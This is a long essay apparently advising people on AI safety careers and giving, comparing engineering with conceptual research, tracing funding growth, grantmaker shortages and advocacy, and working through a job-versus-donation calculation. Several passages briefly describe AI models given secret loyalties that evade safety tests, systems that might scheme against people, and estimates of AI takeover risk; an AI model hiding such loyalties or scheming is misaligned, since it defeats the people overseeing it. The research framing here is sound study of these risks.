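Engineering suits people who want to find out fairly quickly whether they are good at it. A programmer who tries Jones's test will know within weeks whether the new feature works, and an employer can learn a lot from a short trial. Conceptual researchers may wait years for evidence that an argument was right. Engineering is easier to check, but code can still run smoothly and give false results, as the harness that recorded failures as successes did. Once the developers had found that bug, though, nobody could reasonably dispute it.

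Engineering skills are also useful elsewhere. Someone who can run a large computing cluster could move to another safety group, or return to an ordinary technology job and earn to give. Fewer employers would value an essay on how AI systems might seize power. This advantage may shrink, particularly for junior engineers, as AI takes over more programming.

Engineers also don't have to decide what to study. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and give up on poor ones, and MATS Research calls it perhaps the most elusive skill to cultivate. Someone who lacks it but writes excellent code can join a team that already has a direction.

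### Poor agendas and more capable models

Good engineering does little to reduce AI risk if the research direction is wrong. By 2024 Anthropic had solved some difficult engineering problems to use sparse autoencoders on a large model. *EIS XIII*, a critique of that research, argued that Anthropic hadn't yet shown the method to be more useful in practice than simpler ones. It still described the research as worth doing and cited promising results from other groups. But if the method never proves more useful than the simpler ones, the engineering behind it, including the data-shuffling system, will have reduced the risk very little.

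One could answer that nobody knows whether an idea works at scale until engineers build the large version, and that a clear failure saves others from trying the same thing. This is true if the team compares its method with simpler ones and is willing to publish a disappointing result. An engineer can ask about both before accepting a job. Engineers who build tools depend less on any one research agenda, since an evaluation framework is still useful after one of the projects using it fails, but they may find it harder to tell how much good they have done.

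Some engineering also makes AI more capable. GPT-3, Jones's example of how much engineers contribute to research, was a large advance in capability, and a faster version of PyTorch helps everyone who trains models with it. Jones's list of places to apply originally included Cohere, a company that builds language models, but no longer does. A reader had objected that Cohere's website seemed to focus on everyday misuse and that the company looked more likely to increase extreme risks than to reduce them.

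Better safety scores aren't conclusive either. Gringras notes, citing earlier research, that these scores rise with a model's general ability, so a team could improve them mainly by making its model more capable.

Engineers can limit this problem by choosing work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as checking that a model's reasoning is never passed to the reward system. Other people are also less likely to do such work. But avoiding everything that might improve a product would rule out most of the jobs described here, including much of the work on evaluations, since companies use the same tools to find ordinary faults. A more practical test is whether the work would help safety researchers much more than it would help people trying to make models more capable. Speeding up all of a company's training runs would usually fail that test, even if the safety team uses the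 same computers.

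## The case for conceptual and strategic research

Conceptual and strategic researchers try to help people decide which experiments deserve a year of an engineer's time, and to help donors, companies and governments make similar decisions. They usually produce only a document, but if its argument is right and the right people read it, it can redirect far more work than its author could have done alone. A persuasive but mistaken argument can misdirect just as much work, and years may pass before anyone notices the error.

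### From an argument to a decision

An engineer can't work out what to test from the general worry that AI might concentrate power in a few hands. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes more specifically how this could happen. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems loyal to one person. Or the chief executive of an AI company could use the company's best systems to give other systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.

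This account of the threat distinguishes models that pursue goals nobody intended from models that faithfully serve someone they shouldn't. Tests for unintended goals might miss a secretly loyal model, which could behave perfectly until the person it served gave it an order. A safety team worried about coups therefore needs other experiments. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* includes research on detecting secret loyalties among the group's plans for 2026.

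Conceptual research can also change what people count as a good outcome. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration. Companies can copy software cheaply, so if AI systems can suffer, those suffering may one day far outnumber people. That made the question worth studying even though nobody knew the answer. 80,000 Hours reports that "AI welfare" is now on the agenda at Anthropic, and that researchers at other major AI companies are considering whether AI could be conscious. It credits Shulman and Bostrom with pioneering the idea, though chatbots that talk about their feelings might have forced the companies to consider it anyway.

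As an example of strategic research, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) asked in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* what else the world would have to deal with if AI greatly accelerated research. Research effort now grows slowly because it takes decades to raise and train a scientist. Once AI systems can stand in for scientists, it could grow much faster. In the forum post announcing the paper, they write that this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They would expect very rapid progress even if AI didn't speed up its own improvement, companies stopped adding computing power and algorithms improved more slowly than before.

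If AI compresses a century of technological progress into ten years, governments might not speed up to match. Weapons would become a century more advanced while diplomats spent those ten years negotiating a treaty to control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people need to prepare now for several problems besides AI systems with the wrong goals, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and races to grab resources in space.

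Some people did change their plans in response to this research. Forethought reports on its *Donate* page that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of problems, which put extreme concentration of power second. A note in 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* partly confirms this, describing the article as largely based on the coups paper. That paper had recommended that companies write a ban on assisting coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Forethought has since advised companies on their specs. It also says its research led to a new venture capital fund for AI safety, founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator.

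This is good evidence that the research reached decision-makers, and weaker evidence that their decisions improved. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so its staff were more likely than most to take the argument seriously. Forethought gives no figure for how many readers changed jobs or how much money was redirected.

### What a 1% improvement is worth

The main argument for this research is that it can make much larger sums of AI safety spending more effective. Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of strategic research makes $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending 1% more effective. That $1 billion would then do as much good as $1.01 billion would have done without the research, so the research is worth about $10 million in donations. Forethought budgeted between $4.1 million and $5.1 million for 2026, depending on how much it could raise. A year of its work would cover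 that budget if it made the same $1 billion about half a percent more effective.

The $10 million estimate may even be too low, because the research in this example improves all the spending, while new donations would fund only marginal projects. If marginal projects did half as much good per dollar as the average project, matching the research would take $20 million in new donations.

But the 1% is invented, and it's hard to replace with a measurement. Funders usually move some money from one project to another rather than make every project slightly better. To gain 1% on $1 billion, they could move $50 million to projects that do 20% more good per dollar. An outsider might be able to confirm that the $50 million moved, but the 20% depends on a comparison between, say, preventing coups and preventing accidents, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a dollar spent on either reduces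 the risk. If the new projects are 20% worse, the research has reduced the value of the funding by $10 million.

Credit is also hard to assign. A funder may have moved the money because of an alarming test result, or because four groups made the same argument. In the second case, each group might claim the whole $10 million. And if someone else would have published the idea a year later, the research deserves credit only for the effects of having it a year earlier. Donors have similar trouble working out what their grants achieved, but they at least know how much they gave. The leverage argument is a good reason to want some people doing this research, but it can't show that a particular paper did more good than a particular donation.

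### A few people and everyone else

Supporters of this research often think that a few people account for most of its value. Forethought names Bostrom, Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as examples of early thinkers whose work was crucial in starting much of today's effort on AI risk, though it admits they didn't get everything right. An older careers guide, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, warned that until recently it had been very hard for researchers to enter the field unless they could quickly become one of its top 30 or so people. In its *Expression of interest* form, Forethought asks its staff to look for "the very most important questions, rather than the many very important questions".

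A plausible reason for such inequality is that anyone can reuse an idea for free. The second person to explain a danger therefore adds much less than the first, while two engineers can build two different tools.

The evidence is thin, though. It comes mostly from people looking back and naming those whose ideas caught on, and they would name only a few people even if the ideas had grown out of conversations among dozens. The early thinkers also had the best chance of being first because the field was almost empty. Today's work is more collective. After Lizka described the job in *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* in October 2025, one colleague replied that most of the group's pieces have more than one author. Another said that two people often stand at a whiteboard and try to make sense of a confusing issue together.

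If the claim is even roughly true, it matters a lot to anyone choosing a career. Lizka guessed that about 50 people were giving this kind of work significant attention. Suppose that one of them produced research as valuable as $100 million in donations and the other 49 produced nothing. The average would be $2 million, more than almost any donor has given, but 49 of the 50 would have done more good by donating $1,000. Newcomers therefore need some reason to think they would be near the top, which is hard to find in a field where nobody can easily tell who is right.

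### Arguments that keep reversing

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, imagines a hiker who carefully works out the best direction and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass needle has come loose, which makes those adjustments worthless. Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for a discovery like this, which would overturn earlier conclusions about where to direct effort. Finding one could be worth more than years of good work in the wrong direction.

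A consideration that reverses a conclusion may itself be overturned by another. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, which is a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons. Someone will almost certainly develop it eventually, though, so it would be better for responsible people to develop it first. But they are already ahead, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare. Then again, nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, so starting at once would leave more time for serious preparation. However, superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, while nanotechnology wouldn't remove the dangers of AI, so it's better to oppose the funding. But opposing it would annoy the scientists, whose cooperation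 might achieve more than blocking the funding would.

Two equally careful researchers who stopped one step apart in this reasoning would have given opposite advice, and Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the reasoning was complete. People trying to live an ordinary good life are less likely to face this problem, because billions of others have tried before them and learned from the results, whereas nobody has ever guided a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence.

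The lack of feedback also makes it hard to know whom to trust. Neel Nanda, who does experimental research on how models work inside, complains in *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* that this work leads audiences to take Nanda's views on strategy too seriously. Nanda argues that some researchers do well when experiments keep correcting them, but form bad views about strategy and never drop them because the evidence against those views is never strong enough. A good record in experiments is therefore only weak evidence of good strategic judgement.

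Strategy researchers mostly rely on each other's comments instead. At Forethought, managers give detailed feedback every week and colleagues comment on drafts. A new recruit who used to do empirical research still missed getting quicker feedback from reality, and said it sometimes felt as if they were "just writing in Google Docs with unclear prospects of getting anywhere". Colleagues can also miss an assumption they all share. The recruit worried that the group was a bit of an echo chamber, and Lizka had a similar concern about proposals to make deals with AI systems that might otherwise scheme against people, since these proposals seem to take for granted what such systems will be like.

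People at Forethought don't entirely agree on what good work looks like, either. Lizka thinks they too often look for problems they can solve, when it would be better to admit they are confused and try to understand what is happening. One colleague feared that too much emphasis on impact could kill curiosity, but said others there wanted more emphasis on impact because they thought most work on the future of AI was poor and wouldn't matter.

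Researchers can make their arguments easier to check by separating out the questions an experiment could answer. For example, an engineer can plant a secret loyalty in a model and see whether a colleague finds it, even though nobody can test how likely a coup is.

### Influence in the wrong direction

Policymakers sometimes act on speculative research. After Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the UN Secretary-General's office invited him to advise it on the subject. He then contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation and new international institutions.

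80,000 Hours also gives a much less encouraging example, in which a mistaken argument was influential. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted imminent global famine. President Nixon signed a law creating a commission on population growth, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for getting water, electricity or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. The book was hardly the only cause of these policies, but 80,000 Hours considers the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful.

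Publishing is also hard to undo. If ten researchers separately think of a risky idea and nine decide to keep it private, the tenth can still release it, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* cites this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, when warning how easily people can make things worse by accident. Showing the draft to someone cautious before publishing it is an easy precaution.

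### Who does well at it

There are very few jobs in conceptual and strategic research. Forethought, which 80,000 Hours calls the clearest example of an organisation focused on this work, had six researchers in October 2025. By mid-2026 it had 15 staff across all roles, according to its job advertisement *Operations Associate / Manager*. The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that it planned to hire one conceptual researcher and up to three empirical ones. Two older employers, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have closed.

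People can also work alone or at a university, but 80,000 Hours guesses that this is usually less effective, because they get less feedback and have fewer ways to influence decisions. One Forethought researcher, who had worked independently for a couple of years, thought their work was far better after joining because they could tackle more important questions and no longer had to keep looking for projects.

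Outside academia, applicants don't need a particular degree. 80,000 Hours looks for people who have research taste, can reach a reasonable view on a vague question and write well. They also have to enjoy speculative work whose conclusions they often can't check, and be willing to change their minds. Lizka adds that it helps to notice one's own confusion without being paralysed by it, and to try out a way of thinking and drop it if it proves useless.

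Another Forethought researcher said the group needed people with clear opinions about what is important, who can defend them in good faith, more than it needed people to write up ideas. Many excellent students have had little practice at this because their teachers set the questions. They can still start as junior fellows, who at first work mostly with senior researchers and are expected to spend 20% to 50% of their time exploring their own directions.

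80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 or 20 hours on one question to see what the work is like, and perhaps publishing the result. Mistakes in an essay are harder to notice than mistakes in code, so the writer should send it to someone who is likely to disagree. It's a good sign if that person changes their mind about something or has to think hard to say what is wrong, and a bad sign if their main objection is one the writer could have found in an afternoon's reading. 80,000 Hours also suggests trying technical safety or AI governance research first, which has more concrete topics and better feedback, and anyone who finds that they depend on that feedback should probably stay there.

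### Ideas that nobody carries out

Some critics think the field already has more good ideas than it uses. The head of the French think tank CeSIA argues this in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, but a company that adopted every best practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. The paper estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Yet American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) makes the related complaint that researchers often get more status and better pay than people who start organisations.

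But the case for political will uses strategic research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world carried on roughly as it was, and about 7% under a strong international agreement to slow down. After the essay appeared, Greenblatt said the reduction would probably be significantly smaller, and its author agreed to change the 7% to 19%. Even the revised figures would make political will extremely valuable, but they are one researcher's judgement. Someone also has to work out what an agreement should contain before anyone can campaign for it.

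Other readers doubted that today's best practices are good enough. One expected future AI systems to keep learning while in use, and feared that campaigning for tests that wouldn't work on them could do more harm than good. The author replied that people would find out whether the existing practices are enough by applying them, and accepts that open questions, such as whether AI can be sentient, need more research. The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

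It's also hard to separate founders from thinkers. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that the best organisations were started by people who also wrote a lot and developed a good model of the problem while running them. Forethought has hired someone to get its recommendations carried out, and planned to pilot a programme in 2026 to help people found projects based on its research.

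The critics are most convincing about papers on dangers that experts already accept and governments ignore. Someone who could write such a paper competently, but is also good at talking to officials or running a team, would probably do more good as an advocate or founder. The critics are less convincing about the few people who might find an important problem that nobody has noticed, since no one can campaign about a problem until someone finds it.

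## Whether money or people are scarcer

AI safety has far more money than a few years ago, and its largest funders say they can't find enough skilled people to spend it well. For the field as a whole, experienced people are therefore scarcer than money. But many beginners can't find jobs, and some useful organisations can't raise money because the big funders have no time to assess them or don't want to be associated with them.

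### From $9 million to over $1 billion

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

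Most other funders are growing too. The figures below are often rough estimates from what the funders have said in public.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | nothing | $250 million |
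| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons, launched in 2026 | nothing | $20 million |

These add up to about $535 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though the totals may count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Longview's 2026 figure assumes the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers what the foundation calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

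Even $1.8 billion is small compared with spending on some other causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. Coefficient concludes that AI safety is underfunded for the size of the risk. That can be true even while money goes unspent, because the field might need many more good projects but have nobody to start them.

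### What Anthropic and OpenAI might add

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of it a year would come to $37 billion, and Ransohoff's upper estimate is $100 billion. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a similar figure of around $40 billion in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But Berger's figure doesn't confirm the estimate, because, as TNW points out, he was essentially restating Ransohoff's model and Coefficient stands to benefit more than almost anyone.

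Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, which made its share of the money easier to estimate. The company has put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. These were worth about $74 billion on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which Anthropic's matching scheme could more than triple. At the offer price of $83 a share, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching come to about $136 billion. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth another $112 billion at that price.

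The founders could change their minds. Anthropic's filing for the share sale calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. In 2010 some of the world's richest people signed the Giving Pledge, promising to give most of their fortunes to charity, and an article in Fortune (2026) says their follow-through looks underwhelming.

All these sums also depend on the share price. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, but a Fortune article from early December reported that they were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as the news site TechCrunch reported, the first increase would come at about $124.50.

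Hardly anyone can give the shares away yet. Most shareholders may have to wait up to 180 days, or until about mid-May 2027, and the founders must hold most of theirs for up to a year. Employees may then put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for charity until the donor recommends a recipient. These funds don't have to pay out anything in a given year, so the money could stay there for a long time.

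Much of it will also go to other causes. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, perhaps by paying the people affected directly. Olson notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that Anthropic will keep its own AI safety research inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion, but it also funds medical research and local communities. Global health experts want a share as well, and the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) includes proposals for vaccines and maternal health. Berger told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

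*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model, estimates that about $6.84 billion a year would go to AI safety in the strict sense, or roughly 2% of the assets it counts. This depends on the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders both being able to sell their shares, and in the model funding rises sharply only in 2028. A crash in AI shares would reduce both sources at once.

Even heavy discounting leaves a lot of money, though. If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, about as much as all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Money will most likely become easier to get, but it would be risky to give up a salary on the assumption that it will arrive on time. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX was funding the field, and had to compete for much less money after FTX collapsed.

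### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

Funders need people to decide where the money goes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats a rough estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people in the world assess AI safety grants.

The best evidence that this is too few comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. It tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If it had already been funding every good project in 2024, the extra $100 million would have gone to worse ones and the average would have fallen. Apparently it had been missing good projects because it lacked the staff to assess them. However, the team was judging its own grants. AI progress was also drawing more researchers into the field, so some of the good projects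 may not have existed in 2024.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient often has no slightly weaker candidate to hire instead.

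By Muehlhauser's own account, the $30 million that a new grantmaker directs would usually be spent later anyway. The grantmaker therefore adds the value that the delay would have lost, plus any improvement in the choice of projects, rather than the full $30 million. The loss from delay can be large. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about a grant that let two researchers leave a major AI company and start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower.

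Coefficient has also made its grantmakers' job more time-consuming. They now spend less time choosing among applications and more time looking for gaps, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, and persuading people to found organisations to fill them. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this.

One reader couldn't reconcile the shortage of grantmakers with the number of good organisations that still wanted money, and named five, including METR and MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF recruits temporary grantmakers, sometimes including this reader, who spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of funds. The reader argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

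Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and other donors' money is harder to get.
- It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and Coefficient can't reassess every organisation every few months.
- It is waiting for an assessment that nobody has time to do.

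He added that SFF mostly responds to applications, which takes much less time than creating new organisations.

This reply explains how money and grantmakers can both be scarce, but it also gives other donors a reason to keep giving. Only the last two problems come from a lack of staff. An organisation that wants to depend less on Coefficient needs money from other donors, and with enough money, Coefficient could lower its standard and fund projects that now fall below it.

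Another reader was sceptical because, if about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 are grantmakers, there are 28 workers for each grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten people. Some of those workers are employed by companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 is probably too low, and that a better comparison would count the people who could be working on AI safety with funding. The reader wasn't convinced, and suggested that some grantmakers should do direct work instead.

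The reader's arithmetic suggests that grantmakers have enough time to review the organisations that already exist, so the need for more grantmakers depends mostly on whether they can create good new organisations. Muehlhauser admits that founders are scarce too, but thinks grantmakers can find more if they spend more time looking.

Rejected applicants were angrier. One complained that organisations advertise a shortage of people, reject applicants because too many applied, and then say they would have taken everyone eligible with more funding. The reader who had worked for SFF no longer urges suitable friends to apply for such jobs, because so many very capable people put a lot of effort into applications without success.

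Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient has hired several people straight from university who became successful grantmakers, but it can take only so many before it needs more managers. Hazell said that plenty of bright, committed applicants lack other qualities the job needs, such as being good at judging people and at noticing what nobody is working on.

An employer that leaves a post empty has decided that hiring the best remaining applicant would be worse than hiring nobody. This may be sensible, since a poor grantmaker uses up a manager's time and might fund something harmful. But the shortage is then of people who meet a very high standard, so an ordinary applicant can infer almost nothing from it about their own chances. Someone who is curious about grantmaking should apply, but shouldn't turn down a good job because they have read that the field desperately needs grantmakers.

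### Which workers are scarce

Junior researchers aren't scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than the sceptical reader's estimate of how many people work in the field. Many of these fellows will compete for the same jobs.

The MATS training programme shows the same imbalance. Applications have been growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up working on AI safety has grown only 1.25-fold. If those rates continued for three years, there would be almost six times as many applications but only about twice as many researchers.

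Organisations can't hire all the extra applicants because they don't have enough senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the work suffers. Employers therefore choose the few beginners who need almost no help, and turn down others who would have become good researchers with a year of training. Applications to mentor at MATS have been growing 2.2-fold a year, even faster than applications from fellows. So there may be plenty of researchers willing to supervise someone for a few months, but a shortage of people able to manage new employees permanently.

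An experienced researcher who joins such an organisation contributes their own work and makes it possible to hire others. Research managers can also make further hiring possible, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers. Someone who has spent ten years running engineering teams may be much harder to replace than a recent graduate with better machine-learning skills.

Senior operations staff, who run finances, hiring and other daily work, are also hard to find. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers, even if it has the money. Many of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but employers usually have to choose between beginners who care about AI risk and experienced managers who don't. Policy employers seem to want people who understand both AI and government, though little recent evidence is public.

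The evidence on all of these shortages is weak. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, particularly MATS and Coefficient, and its author had worked in the field for only four months. It found no solid evidence that founders are scarce, although people often say they are.

A shortage of senior people can also be partly a shortage of money. Anthropic has advertised a research engineering job at nearly twice FAR.AI's top salary for similar work. A nonprofit with a larger budget could compete for some of the people it says it can't find, though it would sometimes only be taking them from another safety team.

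### Where an individual's donation still goes far

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend projects to other donors two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some excellent projects, and Coefficient expects new donors would also notice opportunities it has missed. For example, it admits it was slow to see how valuable technical safety research had become, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some.

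Coefficient based the two-to-five range on its own judgement and published no calculation to support it. The range applies to projects that Coefficient recommends to people who ask it for advice, and it invites donors who give at least $250,000 a year to ask. The range may not apply to a $5,000 donation to a well-known research group. Some of the funding gaps may also have closed since Coefficient gave the range, as other funders have grown.

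#### Groups that need other donors

Some organisations need money from several sources to be credible or independent. A conservative think tank will influence Republicans more easily if conservatives fund it, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Many of Coefficient's best grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one funder.

If an organisation refuses to take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. This less than doubles the value of the donation, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on another project. Suppose a dollar does two units of good at this organisation and one unit at the other project. The donor's dollar produces two units, and the Good Ventures dollar produces two instead of one, so the donation adds three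 units in total. If the organisation is no better than the other project, the match adds nothing.

Other groups can't get any money from Good Ventures. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences. Todd guessed that such groups could reach only about a quarter of the money available to the field. He estimated that in a recent SFF round they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other groups to get funding. Longview now has a fund for research on digital minds, so that gap has probably narrowed.

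#### Political advocacy

The 2026 essay *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* argues that individuals should fund political advocacy rather than research. It says companies can ignore safety research that slows them down unless the law requires them to use it. Large funders have given research groups tens of millions of dollars each but are much more cautious about lobbying.

American law is one reason. Donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, from their taxable income, but these charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but donors get no deduction. Individuals can give to 501(c)(4) groups, but most foundations avoid doing so because the rules are burdensome, and many donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes can't.

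Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies lobby on many issues besides AI safety. OpenAI alone spent about $3 million. The essay also counted only three policy grants among 158 on Coefficient's website, but a reader pointed out several large ones it had missed.

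Funding for advocacy has also grown. In July 2026 Anthropic gave another $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, bringing Anthropic's total to $40 million (Anthropic 2026). The group can't use the new money to influence elections. Other advocacy groups don't benefit from it directly, and people who want to campaign against AI companies may not want an AI company to fund them. The Public Benefit Fund won't help them either, since Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations.

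Tax rules affect how much a donor can give at the same personal cost. In the essay's example, someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. The first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, isn't deductible. The remaining $975,000 reduces the donor's federal tax by 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs them $658,750. For the same cost, they could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) group, which would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Someone who earns $200,000 and gives $1,000 gets no federal deduction from either gift, so they only need to compare how much good each group would do with the money.

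Some readers thought the essay drew the line in the wrong place. One named several ordinary charities that also do advocacy, such as PauseAI and Palisade, and said nearly all of them are short of money too, because most big funders dislike campaigns about extinction. So a donor can support advocacy and still take the deduction. Another reader, with five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in the British government, had found only one or two AI safety jobs to apply for in the past 6 to 12 months. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that skilled people in advocacy are waiting for money, the reverse of the situation in research.

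An extra dollar for advocacy probably faces less competition than an extra dollar for research, but this doesn't prove that it does more good. Lobbying can fail completely or help pass a bad law, and outsiders often can't tell which lobbyists are effective. The reader who defended the charities liked ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, partly because it explains its work in detail. But it was accepting only gifts of at least $100,000.

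#### Small early grants

In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project run by students connected with Stanford. The project became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time. Coefficient remembers this grant better than grants that failed, but this one shows that a useful organisation may need little money at the start.

Large funders find small grants awkward to make. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year has to give out about $600,000 a week on average, so spending a week on a $20,000 request is hard to justify. A donor who already knows the applicant may need only an evening to decide. The Long-Term Future Fund specialises in small grants, but it gave only about $3 million in 2025 and has warned of delays. Manifund, a platform where donors can see every proposal, sometimes pays out within days. BlueDot started making quick grants to new projects in 2026 and hopes to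 expand them tenfold to about $4 million.

When a donor finds an unfunded project, other people may have already rejected it for good reasons. 80,000 Hours warns professional grantmakers about the same problem, though these grantmakers can consult colleagues who know the applicant's history. An individual donor can at least ask the applicant who else has seen the proposal and what they said, then check the answer with one of them.

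## Comparing a year of work with a donation

Suppose a safety organisation offers a job to an engineer who could instead stay at a technology company and donate $75,000 a year. The engineer can compare the two options by measuring both in dollars donated to that organisation:

- Gain from taking the job = the engineer's value to the organisation − the next-best candidate's value + the good that candidate does elsewhere
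- Gain from donating = the amount given × the value of a marginal dollar

The value of a marginal dollar is 1 if the engineer would give to the same organisation, and higher if another group would do more with the money.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The organisation's managers think a good engineer's work is worth $500,000 a year, so they would be equally happy with $500,000 in extra donations. They pay the engineer a salary of $150,000 and would pay the runner-up for the job the same. The example assumes for now that the runner-up would do nothing useful elsewhere and that the donation would go to the same organisation.

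| What happens if the engineer declines | Taking the job adds | Donating adds |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up takes it and does 80% as well | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| The runner-up takes it and does 85% as well | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| The runner-up takes it and does 90% as well | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| The post stays empty | $350,000 | $75,000 |

The salary matters only in the last row, where the organisation would save $150,000 by hiring nobody.

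The two options are equally good if the runner-up would do the job 85% as well, because the donation is worth 15% as much as the work. Someone who could donate only $20,000 should take the job unless the runner-up would do more than 96% as well, but for someone who could donate $200,000 the threshold is 60%. No employer can judge a runner-up to within five percentage points, so the calculation can't settle close cases like the engineer's. It is more useful to people who could donate very little or a great deal, and to anyone who learns that the job would otherwise stay unfilled.

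What the runner-up does instead can also change the answer. If the runner-up would do the job 90% as well, but takes a different safety job when the engineer accepts and adds $30,000 of value there, then accepting is worth $80,000 and is better than donating. The $30,000 must count only what the runner-up adds beyond what the person they displace would have added.

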